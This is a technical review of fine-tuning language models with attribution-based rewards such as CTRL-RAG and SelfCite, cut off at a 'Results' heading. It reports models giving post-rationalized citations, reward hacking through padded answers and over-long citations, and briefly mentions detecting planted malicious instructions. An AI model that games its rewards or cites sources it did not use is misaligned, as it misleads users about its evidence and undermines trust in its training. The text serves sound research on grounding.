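# Attribution as a training signal: fine-tuning language models to use the evidence they are given

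## What grounding means and how attribution measures it

Language models often receive material along with a question, such as search results, the output of a tool call, an image, or facts the user has stated. A model can answer from this material or from what its weights already store, and a correct answer may look the same either way. Attribution methods estimate how far an output depended on each part of the input. Researchers built them to inspect finished models, but since 2025 they have increasingly used the estimates as a signal in fine-tuning, the further training after pretraining, aiming to produce models that use the evidence they are given. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on text generation with traceable evidence, from a literature search in February 2025. Only 45% of them trained a model, mostly by supervised fine-tuning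 and less often by reinforcement learning.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the difficulty. A user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model has a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. It may have taken the name from the document, or it may have produced the name from memory and added the citation afterwards because the words matched, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The answer and the citation are the same in both cases.

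A reward for correctness has the same problem. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For questions with known answers, a common score, written out in *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), is 1 if the reference answer appears in the response and 0 if it does not. This score does not depend on the documents, so "Berlin" earns 1 whether the model took it from the document or from memory, and training on more questions of the same sort would not separate the two. The reward does favour using the document when memory fails and only the document leads to the right answer. The more training questions the model can already answer from memory, therefore, the less a correctness reward teaches it about using evidence.

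Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, looked for the effect of such rewards in three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. All three started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and learned to search and answer by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers and, in R-Search, for steps in the search as well. Khan and Bhuyan gave each model five fixed passages and asked for one citation per sentence. Then they copied four words of the model's answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the model again. In one case, the untrained baseline had named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After they pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited the summary instead.

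On Natural Questions, a standard set of search questions, the baseline's citation followed the pasted words in 14.0% of claims, compared with 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% for the three agents. R-Search did 3 points worse than the baseline on one of the four datasets, and no other change was statistically significant. This is decent evidence that correctness rewards do not fix citations as a side effect. But the study covers only one 7-billion-parameter base model, the agents could not run their own searches, and a shift of less than about 7 points could have gone undetected. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that a model that cites the doctored passage may be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage now contains the words.

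Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers has a related weakness. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) contrast two training examples. The first gives a context stating that Emmy loved playing the violin and asks what instrument Emmy played, so a model needs the context to answer. The second replaces Emmy with Einstein, so a model can give the reference answer from memory. They fine-tuned three 7B-class models on general instruction data and tested them during training with contexts that contradicted well-known facts. For Llama2-7B, the share of answers that followed the context rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. Their explanation is that examples like Emmy's have higher loss at first and so dominate the updates. Once the model has learned to use the context for those, examples like Einstein's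 dominate, and the model can reduce their loss further by relying on memory.

Those models are old, and the result does not show that instruction-tuned models ignore the context they are given. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions in three model families. The tuned versions were more likely to answer from memory when the context contradicted it in a terse, unsupported statement. When a coherent passage made the same kind of false claim, both versions followed it 88% to 100% of the time.

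### Dependence and support

In this report, supplied evidence means the documents, tool results, user statements or image that the model receives with the question. Parametric knowledge is what the model can answer from its weights without that evidence. An answer depends on a piece of evidence if the answer would change without it. A piece of evidence supports an answer if it entails the answer, whether or not the model used it. An answer is grounded if it depends on the part of the supplied evidence that supports it.

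A document can support an answer that doesn't depend on it, as when the model answers "Berlin" from memory. An answer can also depend on a document that doesn't support it, as when the model misreads a table and reports the wrong year's revenue. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, called support "corroborative" and dependence "contributive", mainly to separate citation from the tracing of outputs to training data. The terms now also apply to evidence in the prompt. Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the cited document is among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

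Support and dependence are also measured differently. A person or a separate classifier can check support by judging whether the document implies the statement, without using the model that wrote the answer. Measuring dependence requires running that model again or examining its internals, because dependence is a fact about the model.

### Four sources of an attribution score

An attribution score measures how much one part of the input contributed to an output. The part may be a word, a sentence, a document or a region of an image.

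Removal is the most direct way to measure attribution. One deletes part of the input and measures how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. This is the standard for most other methods because it follows directly from the definition of dependence. Its drawback is that each deletion requires another pass through the model.

Gradients estimate the same effect without deleting anything. The model represents each input token as a vector of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the log-probability of the answer changes as those numbers change. Adding up the sizes of these rates over the tokens of a sentence gives the sentence a score. One backward pass covers every part of the input, but it takes considerable extra memory and computation. Gradients also describe only the effect of small changes to the current input, so they may not predict the effect of deleting a whole sentence.

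Attention weights require almost no extra computation, because a transformer computes them anyway. Each attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much information the head carries forward from each. The crude method averages the weights over all heads. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) explain in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that this is unreliable because heads do different jobs, and only some of them track the material that the answer relies on. In one of their examples, about field goals in a football game, one head put its weight on the three distances that the answer mentions, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the text. They instead learn one coefficient per head from a set of removal experiments. The weighted attention then matches removal methods on new inputs with a fraction of the computation.

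The fourth source is the model's own statement, such as a citation or a sentence explaining which of the user's facts mattered. A stated attribution requires no access to the model's internals, and a reader can understand it at once. But it is also generated text, and the Ledger example shows that it can be only loosely connected to what produced the answer. Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were post-rationalized. Khan and Bhuyan found a lower rate, about one in seven on Wikipedia-based questions, using a smaller model and a stricter count. The original test looked only at answers in which the planted words reappeared, but Khan and Bhuyan found that those words appear in 60–74% of answers even when nothing is planted.

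### The removal test

The calculation behind removal is short. Take the answer that the model gave with the document in place and hold it fixed. Ask the model how probable that exact answer is with the document, then how probable it is without, and subtract the logarithms:

drop = log p(answer | question, document) − log p(answer | question)

Suppose the answer has log-probability −0.2 with the document and −3.2 without it. The drop is 3.0, so removing the document makes the answer about 20 times less likely (e³ ≈ 20), taking its probability from about 82% to about 4%. This answer depends heavily on the document. For "Berlin", the log-probabilities might be −0.2 and −0.3. The drop would be 0.1, a factor of 1.1, and the test would show hardly any dependence even though the document fully supports the answer.

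In this test, the model only assigns probabilities to existing text, which takes a single pass and makes the result repeatable. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so long answers tend to produce larger drops than short ones. This becomes a problem when the drop is used as a reward.

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes necessity, where removing the evidence makes the answer less likely, from sufficiency, where the evidence alone keeps it likely. To measure sufficiency, one deletes everything from the context except the evidence. Suppose the answer above, which has log-probability −0.2 with the full context, has log-probability −0.5 when only one cited sentence is left. The sufficiency score is then −0.5 − (−0.2) = −0.3, which means the sentence alone preserves about three quarters of the answer's original probability.

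### ContextCite

The removal test is easy with one document, but deleting each sentence in turn from a hundred-sentence context means running the model a hundred times, and single deletions do not show how sentences act in combination. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a procedure that needs less computation and has become the standard tool for inspecting how a finished model used its context.

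The procedure starts with a response the model has already given. It splits the context into sentences and draws dozens of random subsets of them, with every subset equally likely, so each contains about half the sentences on average. For each subset, the model computes the probability of its original response with only those sentences as context. A linear regression then predicts this probability from which sentences were present, and the weight it assigns to each sentence is that sentence's attribution score. A sentence gets a large positive score if the response was consistently more probable when that sentence was included.

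The regression predicts the logit of the probability, log(p/(1−p)), because a linear model of the probability itself could give values below 0 or above 1. It is fitted with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a given statement usually depends on a handful of sentences, however long the context is, so LASSO suits the problem and needs few draws. In one of their examples, 32 draws are enough for a context of 98 sentences, where ordinary regression would have more unknowns than data points.

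ContextCite tested its scores on two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three tasks: answering questions about a Wikipedia article, answering questions that require several documents, and summarizing news. One test deletes the top-scoring sentences and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls. The other checks whether the scores predict the effect of new random deletions. Using 32 random deletions to compute its scores, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, single deletions and semantic similarity. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, so testing only one model would have given a misleading picture of how well attention works.

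ContextCite measures how much a response depends on a source, not whether the source supports it. This makes it useful for finding malicious instructions hidden in a context, which a check for support would not be expected to flag. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such instructions and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

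Thirty-two extra passes take little compute when someone is inspecting one suspicious answer, but a reinforcement learning run that samples 64 answers per question would need 2,048 extra passes for every question at every step. Training methods therefore tend to use only a few well-chosen removals.

### Three ways to fine-tune

For each example, supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the reference answer, token by token, given the question and the documents. Any change to the weights that does this meets the training objective, even if it improves the model's recall rather than its use of the documents. This is why the Einstein examples are harmful.

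Preference optimization works from pairs: for a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares the model in training, π, with a frozen reference copy, π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage. It minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the scale. The loss falls when the model, relative to its frozen copy, raises the preferred answer more than the rejected one. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, do away with the frozen copy. They use the average log-probability per token, so that length does not decide the comparison, and require the preferred answer to win by a margin γ:

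−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. SimPO doesn't keep a second model in memory, which leaves more room for long documents, so it is used in work on attribution.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no preference pairs or reference answers to imitate. The model samples a group of answers to one question, and each answer receives a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference version.

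Say the group has four answers, two of them correct, with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in small models trained from scratch on puzzles, whether a run learned a rare new behaviour depended on how many groups contained a success by that behaviour. Grounding has the opposite problem with questions that the model always answers correctly from memory, because a correctness reward then pushes the model neither toward the document nor away from it.

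We now multiply each reward by an attribution score between 0 and 1. The first correct answer depends strongly on the document and scores 0.9, while the other hardly depends on it and scores 0.1. The rewards become 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.7, −0.4, −0.7 and −0.7. The correct answer that ignored the document is now below the group's average, so training makes it less likely. This is a strong intervention, and it is right only if the score accurately measures how much an answer depends on the document.

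### Where a score can enter training

The score can be multiplied by a coefficient and added to the usual loss as an extra term, called an attribution loss. The score must be differentiable, so that we can compute how it changes with each of the model's parameters. Log-probability drops and attention weights meet this requirement. Gradient scores do too, but they require differentiating twice. A penalty on input gradients, which works this way, dates from 2017.

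An attribution reward does not have to be differentiable, so the procedure that computes it can delete documents, call another model or run any code. The model samples answers, the procedure scores each one, and GRPO or a similar method uses the scores to train the model. Tan and colleagues use a removal score this way. As in the example above, they add a correctness gate, which multiplies the score by correctness so that a wrong answer gets no reward however faithfully it follows a document. The gate does not prevent reward hacking, where the model raises the measured score without using the evidence any better. Any measure that training optimises carries this risk.

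Researchers can also use a score to choose preference pairs. Chuang and colleagues have a model write a response with citations, sample alternative citations for each statement, and keep those with the best removal score. They use the improved response as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. They then train the model on these pairs with SimPO, whose loss does not include the score.

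Finally, attribution scores can be used to relabel the training data. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found, much as Goyal and colleagues had, that instruction tuning can weaken a model's use of the context. They scored each training example by how much its answer depends on the context, added a special indicator token to those above a threshold, and then fine-tuned as usual. The models trained with the token did better on tasks that depend on the context. Wang and colleagues also found from the scores that context-dependent examples were rare in all three instruction datasets they examined.

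## Rewarding answers that depend on retrieved documents

CTRL-RAG, which Tan and colleagues at Ant Group published in March 2026, turns the removal test into a reward. The model gets a higher reward for an answer that would have been much less likely without one of its supporting documents. The test needs several adjustments to work as a reward, and each one changes what the model learns.

### From a fall in likelihood to a reward

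Each training question comes with documents and with labels marking which of them support the correct answer. The model samples eight answers with all the documents in the prompt. For each answer, one pass gives its log-probability, or log-likelihood. The procedure then deletes one supporting document, leaves everything else in place, including the irrelevant documents, and scores the same answer again. It does this for each supporting document in turn and keeps the largest fall:

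E(y) = log p(y | q, D) − min over supporting d of log p(y | q, D without d)

Suppose a question asks when the director of a film was born. A page on the film names the director, and a biography gives the year of birth. A 25-token answer has log-likelihood −5 with all the documents, −9 without the film page and −15 without the biography. The drops are 4 and 10, so E is 10.

Taking the largest fall lets an answer get full credit for depending on one document, even when the question requires two. When Tan and colleagues tried the average fall instead, mean accuracy on their question-answering tests was almost the same, at 82.0 compared with 82.1 for the largest fall.

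If E is 1 or less, the reward is zero. An E of 1 means the document made the answer about 2.7 times as likely. Tan and colleagues chose this threshold after finding that over 95% of the responses scoring below 1 in their training data contained no discernible information from the supporting documents. Above the threshold, the reward is E/√T, where T is the answer's length in tokens. The answer about the director gets a reward of 10/√25 = 2.

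They then rescale the scores within each group so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and apply the correctness gate. For example, if four answers score 2, 1.5, 1 and 0, and only the second is wrong, rescaling gives 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, and the gate changes the second score to 0. The fourth answer is correct but hardly depends on the documents, so it gets the same reward as the wrong one, and GRPO makes both less likely.

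Rescaling discards the absolute size of the scores. In a group of correct answers that all depend strongly on the documents, the least dependent one still gets 0. Without the threshold, the scores of a group of answers from memory, with falls of between 0.1 and 0.3, would also be stretched over the whole range, and the model would train on noise. The threshold prevents this by giving all of them 0, but the model then learns nothing from the question. A bare "Berlin", whose fall was 0.1 in the earlier example, is one such answer. The reward can therefore do little to move a model from memory to the document on facts it is sure of, unless some of the sampled responses also quote or cite the document. Tan and colleagues found that document numbers and copied details, such as dates, were among the tokens with the largest falls.

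Tan and colleagues compared the gate, which multiplies by the correctness reward, with adding that reward instead. On the larger of their two models, multiplication scored 83.7 on the question-answering tests and addition scored 82.7. On a separate test of faithfulness to the documents, multiplication scored 79.3 and addition scored 80.0. Addition may have done slightly better there because it gives some credit to an answer that follows the documents to a wrong conclusion.

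### What the method needs

The method needs labels on supporting documents, so it works only with datasets that have them. The labels also reduce computation. With two supporting documents, a group of eight answers needs 16 extra passes, compared with 240 if each of 30 documents were deleted in turn.

*Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) describes a method that avoids the need for labels by masking the whole block of retrieved text at once. The trained model depended more on supporting passages than on the others, even though the method doesn't distinguish between them. On a measure of this difference, the method scored 66.7, while masking a random span of the same size scored 2.1. This is probably because irrelevant passages contribute little to the probability of a good answer, so masking them as well barely changes that probability.

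CTRL-RAG also drops the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which normally keeps a model close to its reference version. Tan and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 0.05, and each time training collapsed within 20 steps, with falling rewards and garbled or repetitive text. They attribute this to a conflict between the reward, which raises the probability of an answer given the documents, and the penalty, which discourages such changes. That can't be the whole explanation, because every reward in reinforcement learning moves probabilities away from the reference model. In *CARE-3D*, Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a related score to train agents that answer questions about scanned rooms, and kept a penalty of 0.02. Their attribution reward had a small weight relative to the reward for correct answers, which may be why it worked alongside the penalty. Without the penalty, CTRL-RAG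 lacks a common safeguard against degenerate text, which makes its treatment of length more important.

### Why length matters

Long answers tend to produce larger falls, so the reward has to account for length. Suppose answer A has a fall of 10 over 25 tokens and answer B has a fall of 20 over 100 tokens.

| | Fall | Tokens | No normalization | Divided by T | Divided by √T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
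| Answer A | 10 | 25 | 10 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Answer B | 20 | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 2 |

Without normalization, B's reward is twice A's, although its tokens depend on the document only half as much on average. Dividing by T reverses the order. An extra token then raises the reward only if its fall is above the answer's average so far, so adding a sentence that explains or connects two facts usually lowers the reward. Dividing by √T makes the rewards for A and B equal. An extra token then raises the reward if its fall is more than about half the average, which for A means more than 0.2.

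Tan and colleagues trained with all three versions. With no length control, outputs quickly became verbose and highly repetitive, until they consistently hit the generation limit. Dividing by T hindered learning, and response length didn't change. With √T, responses grew longer at first and then settled at a steady length.

They also report that repeating a citation earns less than giving it the first time, and they attribute this to the √T term. But the token scores they show were computed before dividing by √T, so the division can't explain the difference in those scores. A simpler explanation is that once "Doc 2" has appeared in an answer, the model can predict its next appearance from the answer itself, so removing the document lowers the token's probability only slightly. These small drops still add up if nothing offsets length, which fits the repetition in the run without length control.

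The square root weakens the incentive to write more but does not remove it. If A grew to 100 tokens and kept its average fall of 0.4, its total fall would be 40 and its reward would double to 4. Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) made this argument in general form in *LODESTAR*, a paper on choosing between answers drawn from different documents. With a constant fall of c per token, the reward is c√T, which grows without limit as the response gets longer. The correctness gate does not prevent this, because it only checks that the reference answer appears somewhere in the response, and adding text to a response that contains the answer cannot make it fail.

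Hsu and colleagues also saw this. They reproduced CTRL-RAG with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first fine-tuning it on 1,839 questions with short reference answers and then training it for 300 steps on the reward. They capped responses at 32 tokens, well above the reference answers' average of 3.7. Over five datasets, word overlap with the reference answers (F1) was 0.586 after the supervised stage and 0.592 at step 80, the best checkpoint. By step 300 it had fallen to 0.128, and no answer matched its reference exactly.

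The reward rose throughout this decline. It averaged 0.16 over the steps in which no response reached the cap and 0.35 over those in which every response did. The GPT-4o judge accepted 58% of the final answers, compared with 69% at step 80. Most responses evidently still contained the right answer, followed by padding.

This is strong evidence that the length incentive can ruin a model, but weaker evidence about CTRL-RAG as published. Tan and colleagues used 74,109 examples in their supervised stage and much larger batches, and their response lengths levelled off. Hsu and colleagues also computed the reward with a frozen copy of the model, and they say they do not claim the same collapse would happen at the original scale. The risk seems greatest when the desired answers are only a few words long, because almost any padding makes the response several times longer.

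### What the training achieved

Tan and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The training questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where answering a question usually requires combining several documents. After the supervised stage, they chose questions for reinforcement learning from a pool of about 10,000. For 90% of the chosen questions, between 10% and 87.5% of the sampled answers had been correct. They also kept only questions whose log-probabilities varied widely.

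From the same supervised checkpoint they trained with five rewards: correctness, citation of the supporting documents, an equal mix of the two, dependence alone, and dependence with the correctness gate. They tested each model with and without written reasoning before the answer. The most relevant test is PRGB, which replaces facts with placeholders so that memory is of little use. Its accuracy scores were:

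| Model | Supervised only | Correctness | Citation | Correctness and citation | Dependence | Dependence with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, reasoning | 84.7 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 86.6 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| 8B, no reasoning | 74.1 | 76.6 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| 30B, reasoning | 84.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 | 86.4 | 89.5 | 88.9 |
| 30B, no reasoning | 73.8 | 76.7 | 75.5 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 79.3 |

The paper states that models trained on the dependence reward win "by a margin of over 3 points" in every comparison, but its table contradicts this. Compared with the correctness reward, the gain ranges from 0 to 3.6 points for dependence alone and from 1.0 to 3.0 for the gated version. The gated version beat all three conventional rewards in all four rows, so the effect is probably real, but it is modest, and the table gives only one score per setting, without error bars.

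Averaged over all seven tests, the gated reward beat the mix of correctness and citation by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Averages like these can depend heavily on one test. For the 8B model without reasoning, dependence alone beat correctness by 2.7 points on average, but about 2.5 of those points came from PubMed, a biomedical test where accuracy was 75.6 with dependence and 58.2 with correctness. The mix of correctness and citation reached 74.8 on the same test, so that improvement did not require a dependence score. For the 8B model with reasoning, correctness did better than dependence on two of the three datasets with questions that combine several documents, although Tan and colleagues suggest that dependence helps with such questions.

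Tan and colleagues also measured reference reliance, their term for accuracy with the documents minus accuracy without them. Their final model answered 83.8% of questions correctly with documents and 27.9% without, a difference of 0.559. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, a publicly available instruction-tuned model, the figures were 72% and 29.1%, a difference of 0.429. The two models were trained differently, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the reward. The change during reinforcement learning is more informative about that effect. Reliance rose by 6% while accuracy without documents stayed about the same.

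Accuracy without documents stayed stable, so the model did not improve by memorising more facts. This also means that the rise in reliance comes entirely from the rise in accuracy with documents. A model trained on correctness alone might show the same pattern, but Tan and colleagues give no reliance score for one. The measure also cannot show whether the model now relies on the documents for questions it could already answer from memory, because it answers those correctly with or without them.

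Their measurements of perplexity, which is higher for text that a model finds less likely, are closer to a test of dependence. During training, the model's answers became steadily less likely when the key document was missing. With all the documents present, the answers became more likely early on, then levelled off. The reward was meant to produce this pattern, but because training directly rewards the same quantity, these measurements cannot serve as an independent check of attribution.

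### Scoring the correct answer instead

Hu and colleagues score the known correct answer rather than the model's own output, which CTRL-RAG scores. Their agent answers questions about a scanned room from a given viewpoint. Before answering, it calls one of four tools, which might return a cropped image or a list of objects with their directions and distances. After supervised fine-tuning, the agent often ignored what the tool returned. In one example, it said a pillow was on a bed even when a placeholder had replaced the tool's result. This was correct for one room but wrong for another, where the pillow was on a sofa.

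The reward is the gain in the correct answer's mean log-probability per token when the tool's result replaces the placeholder. If the correct answer "sofa" has log-probability −0.5 with the result and −2.5 with the placeholder, the gain is 2, regardless of what the agent says next. Hu and colleagues compare this gain with those of the other attempts at the same question, convert it to a number between 0 and 1, and give it a weight of 0.2. The reward for a correct answer has a weight of 0.8 at first and 1.2 later.

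This choice removes the length problem, since the model can't add words to the reference answer. It also gives a wrong answer no special credit for being faithful. But the score doesn't measure whether the agent used the evidence, so an agent that retrieves a perfect description of the sofa and then answers "bed" still receives the full gain.

*CIGPO* (2026) gives figures for a similar reward in agents that gather evidence over several turns. The cumulative gain averaged 4.06 in runs that ended in a correct answer, but still averaged 2.10 in runs that ended in a wrong one and 2.97 in runs whose output broke the required format. Some of the difference may arise because the questions answered correctly were easier.

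Scoring the sampled answer therefore suits tasks where a model must learn to use documents it already has. In CTRL-RAG, all eight answers to a question come from the same documents, so scoring the correct answer would give all eight the same number and the model would learn nothing from it. Scoring the correct answer works only when the model's actions determine which documents it gets. One attempt can then retrieve more useful evidence than another, and the model learns from the score to find better documents.

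Several methods apply the second kind of training to search agents. *LOTAPO* (2026) deletes one search turn at a time from the record of an attempt and credits each search according to how much its deletion changes the correct answer's mean log-likelihood. It leaves the agent's final answer out of the scoring model's input, and Hu and colleagues leave out the agent's reasoning, because either could reveal the answer even after the evidence is deleted. For example, if the reasoning already says that a pillow is on the sofa, deleting the tool's result will hardly change the probability of "sofa", and the result will wrongly appear to have contributed little.

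Scoring the sampled answer also risks favouring rare text. A random serial number is almost impossible to guess without the document and easy to copy with it, so copying one scores highly whether or not it is relevant. *LongR* (2026) tested a related reward, given for quotations from a long document, by placing random identifiers in both a relevant and an irrelevant quotation and then switching the question. The quotation relevant to the current question ranked higher each time. This is reassuring, but the test was small and controlled, and it checked only the ranking, so the irrelevant quotation could still have scored above zero.

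What replaces the evidence also matters. Hu and colleagues compared their fixed placeholder with random tokens and with the output of a different tool. Overall accuracy on MSQA, a set of questions about 3D scenes, was 65.7 with the placeholder, 62.2 with random tokens and 21.2 with the other tool's output, far below the 58.1 that the agent scored before reinforcement learning. A different tool may also return evidence for the answer, and then the subtraction no longer measures what the first result contributed. For text, *IG-Search* (2026) subtracts the average over several sets of randomly chosen documents, which look like normal search results but are unlikely to help.

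The gains that Hu and colleagues can trace to the attribution reward are small. With Qwen3-VL-4B, rewarding correct answers and proper format raised MSQA accuracy from 58.1 to 62.6, and adding the attribution reward raised it to 63.2. On questions about whether an object exists, accuracy fell from 76.0 to 71.9. The clearest benefit was on Beacon3D, which was not used in training. There, the share of objects for which the agent answered every question correctly rose from 22.9% to 25.4%. The full system reached 65.7 on MSQA, but more of that gain came from a separate technique that makes the agent try neglected tools than from the attribution reward.

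Hu and colleagues also edited the tool results so that the correct answer changed. The supervised agent's accuracy dropped from 49.7% to 43.4%, while the fully trained agent's dropped only from 56.8% to 55.9%. This is good evidence that the fully trained agent follows its evidence more closely. However, they did not run this test on an agent trained only for correct answers and format, so the attribution reward may not be the cause.

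### Which model does the scoring

Tan and colleagues compute both log-likelihoods with the model being trained, so the measure changes as the model does. The model can therefore raise its reward by lowering the no-document probability. The scoring model that Hu and colleagues describe as fixed stays the same only while they compute one round of rewards. They replace it with the updated model before the next round, so it changes just as much over a whole run.

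*SignRAG* (Rao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to translate sign language with the help of retrieved translations of similar signing. To calculate the retrieval reward, the current model scores its own output with the retrieved text, and a copy frozen for the whole run scores the same output without it, so training cannot change the second score. On a Chinese dataset, the standard translation score (BLEU-4) was 31.22 before reinforcement learning, 31.97 with a reward for translation quality, 31.66 with the retrieval reward alone and 32.91 with both.

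However, using different models for the two scores means the reward can rise even if the trained model makes no better use of retrieval. Suppose a translation has a log-probability per token of −0.8 under the frozen copy without retrieval and −0.7 under the same copy with retrieval. The trained model gives it −0.3 with retrieval. The reward is 0.5, but retrieval accounts for only 0.1 in the frozen copy. The other 0.4 arises because the trained model has become more confident than the copy, which could happen for reasons unrelated to the retrieved text. Rao and colleagues keep a KL penalty, which limits this drift, but part of their reward still encourages it.

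Taking both scores from the frozen copy, as Hsu and colleagues did in their reproduction of CTRL-RAG, avoids the mismatch. The model can then change its reward only by writing different text, though their run shows that padding is enough to change it. The score also gradually goes out of date, because the frozen copy doesn't learn what the model learns during training. If the model learns a fact and begins to answer from memory, the frozen copy's score will still fall sharply when the document is removed.

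## Rewarding citations by removing the cited text

CTRL-RAG needs labels to identify which documents to delete. A model's citations can replace those labels, because each one names the sentences that supposedly support a statement. SelfCite, which Chuang and colleagues at Meta and MIT released in February 2025, deletes those sentences and uses the result to train the model to cite better. The model reads a long context with numbered sentences and answers one statement at a time, following each statement with the numbers of the sentences it cites.

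### The reward

Call the context C, the statement r and the cited sentences E. SelfCite adds the necessity and sufficiency scores from the removal test:

necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The term log p(r | C) appears once with each sign, so it cancels. In the earlier example, necessity was 3.0 and sufficiency was −0.3, so the reward is 2.7, which equals the log-probability with only the cited sentences (−0.5) minus the log-probability without them (−3.2). Because of the cancellation, each citation needs only two passes through the model, both with the question and the earlier part of the answer in the prompt.

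The necessity and sufficiency terms both improve citations. Chuang and colleagues used different scores to choose among the same sampled citations on HotpotQA and measured citation F1, which combines recall (how fully the cited text supports the statement) with precision (whether each cited passage is relevant). GPT-4o judged both. The model's original citations scored 64.1. Choosing by necessity alone gave 66.6, by sufficiency alone 67.0, and by the sum of the two 68.8. Choosing the citation to which the model assigned the highest probability gave 63.4, slightly below the original citations.

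### From scores to training pairs

The starting model was LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned this citation format from 45,000 examples labelled with the help of proprietary models. It writes a complete answer, then samples ten alternative citations for each statement. Many are duplicates, so an average of 4.8 distinct ones remain. The procedure discards any that cover more than 384 tokens, unless they are a single sentence, and keeps the one with the highest reward from the rest.

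In one example, a statement about privacy legislation drew on sentences 302, 303 and 306 of a government report. The model had cited 303, 305 and 306, which scored 0.547. The best alternative cited the three correct sentences and scored 0.578. The small margin doesn't matter because the method uses only the ranking.

This best-of-ten selection works without any training, but it adds sampling and scoring to every answer. To avoid this extra work, Chuang and colleagues paired the selected citations with the originals for 2,000 documents with questions, and trained on these pairs with SimPO. They did not use the dataset's own answers or citations. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone reached 68.4 on HotpotQA, compared with 71.5 for SimPO.

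The rejected citations have to be realistic mistakes. When the rejected responses were instead made by shifting the model's citations a few sentences at random, F1 fell from 64.1 to 41.6. The paper attributes the drop to the difference between random shifts and the model's natural errors.

### Why longer citations are a shortcut

CTRL-RAG's reward could grow with the length of the answer. SelfCite avoids this because it scores all the candidate citations for a statement on the same words. But its reward can still favor longer citations. Adding a sentence to E puts it in the context that should make the statement likely and removes it from the context that should make the statement unlikely. Unless the sentence is distracting, both changes tend to raise the reward or leave it unchanged. In the example above, the statement has log-probability −0.2 with the full context. If it has −3.4 with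 no context, citing the entire context would give a reward of −0.2 − (−3.4) = 3.2, more than the 2.7 for the precise citation.

The 384-token cap rules out the extreme cases. Without it, the selected citations grew from 93.4 to 121.9 tokens on average, and precision on HotpotQA fell from 81.0 to 79.3.

Preference training makes the problem worse. The selected citations are only about ten tokens longer than the originals, but a model can learn "cite more" much more easily than it can learn which sentences matter. Chuang and colleagues therefore balance the lengths. If the rejected response cites fewer sentences than the preferred one, they add random sentences from nearby, and if it cites more, they remove some. The two responses then differ in which sentences they cite but not in how many. The effect on HotpotQA was large (citation length is averaged over all the test sets):

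| Model | Precision | F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Trained without balancing | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |
| Trained with balancing | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |

Without balancing, training made the model worse. Even when the data was balanced, citations became about a quarter longer, and they kept growing with more data. At 8,000 examples they averaged 195.2 tokens, and F1 had fallen back to 64.4. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to SimPO, which has no reference model to keep the trained model close to its starting point. Balancing slowed the growth in length but didn't stop it, so the good result depended on stopping training early.

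### Results

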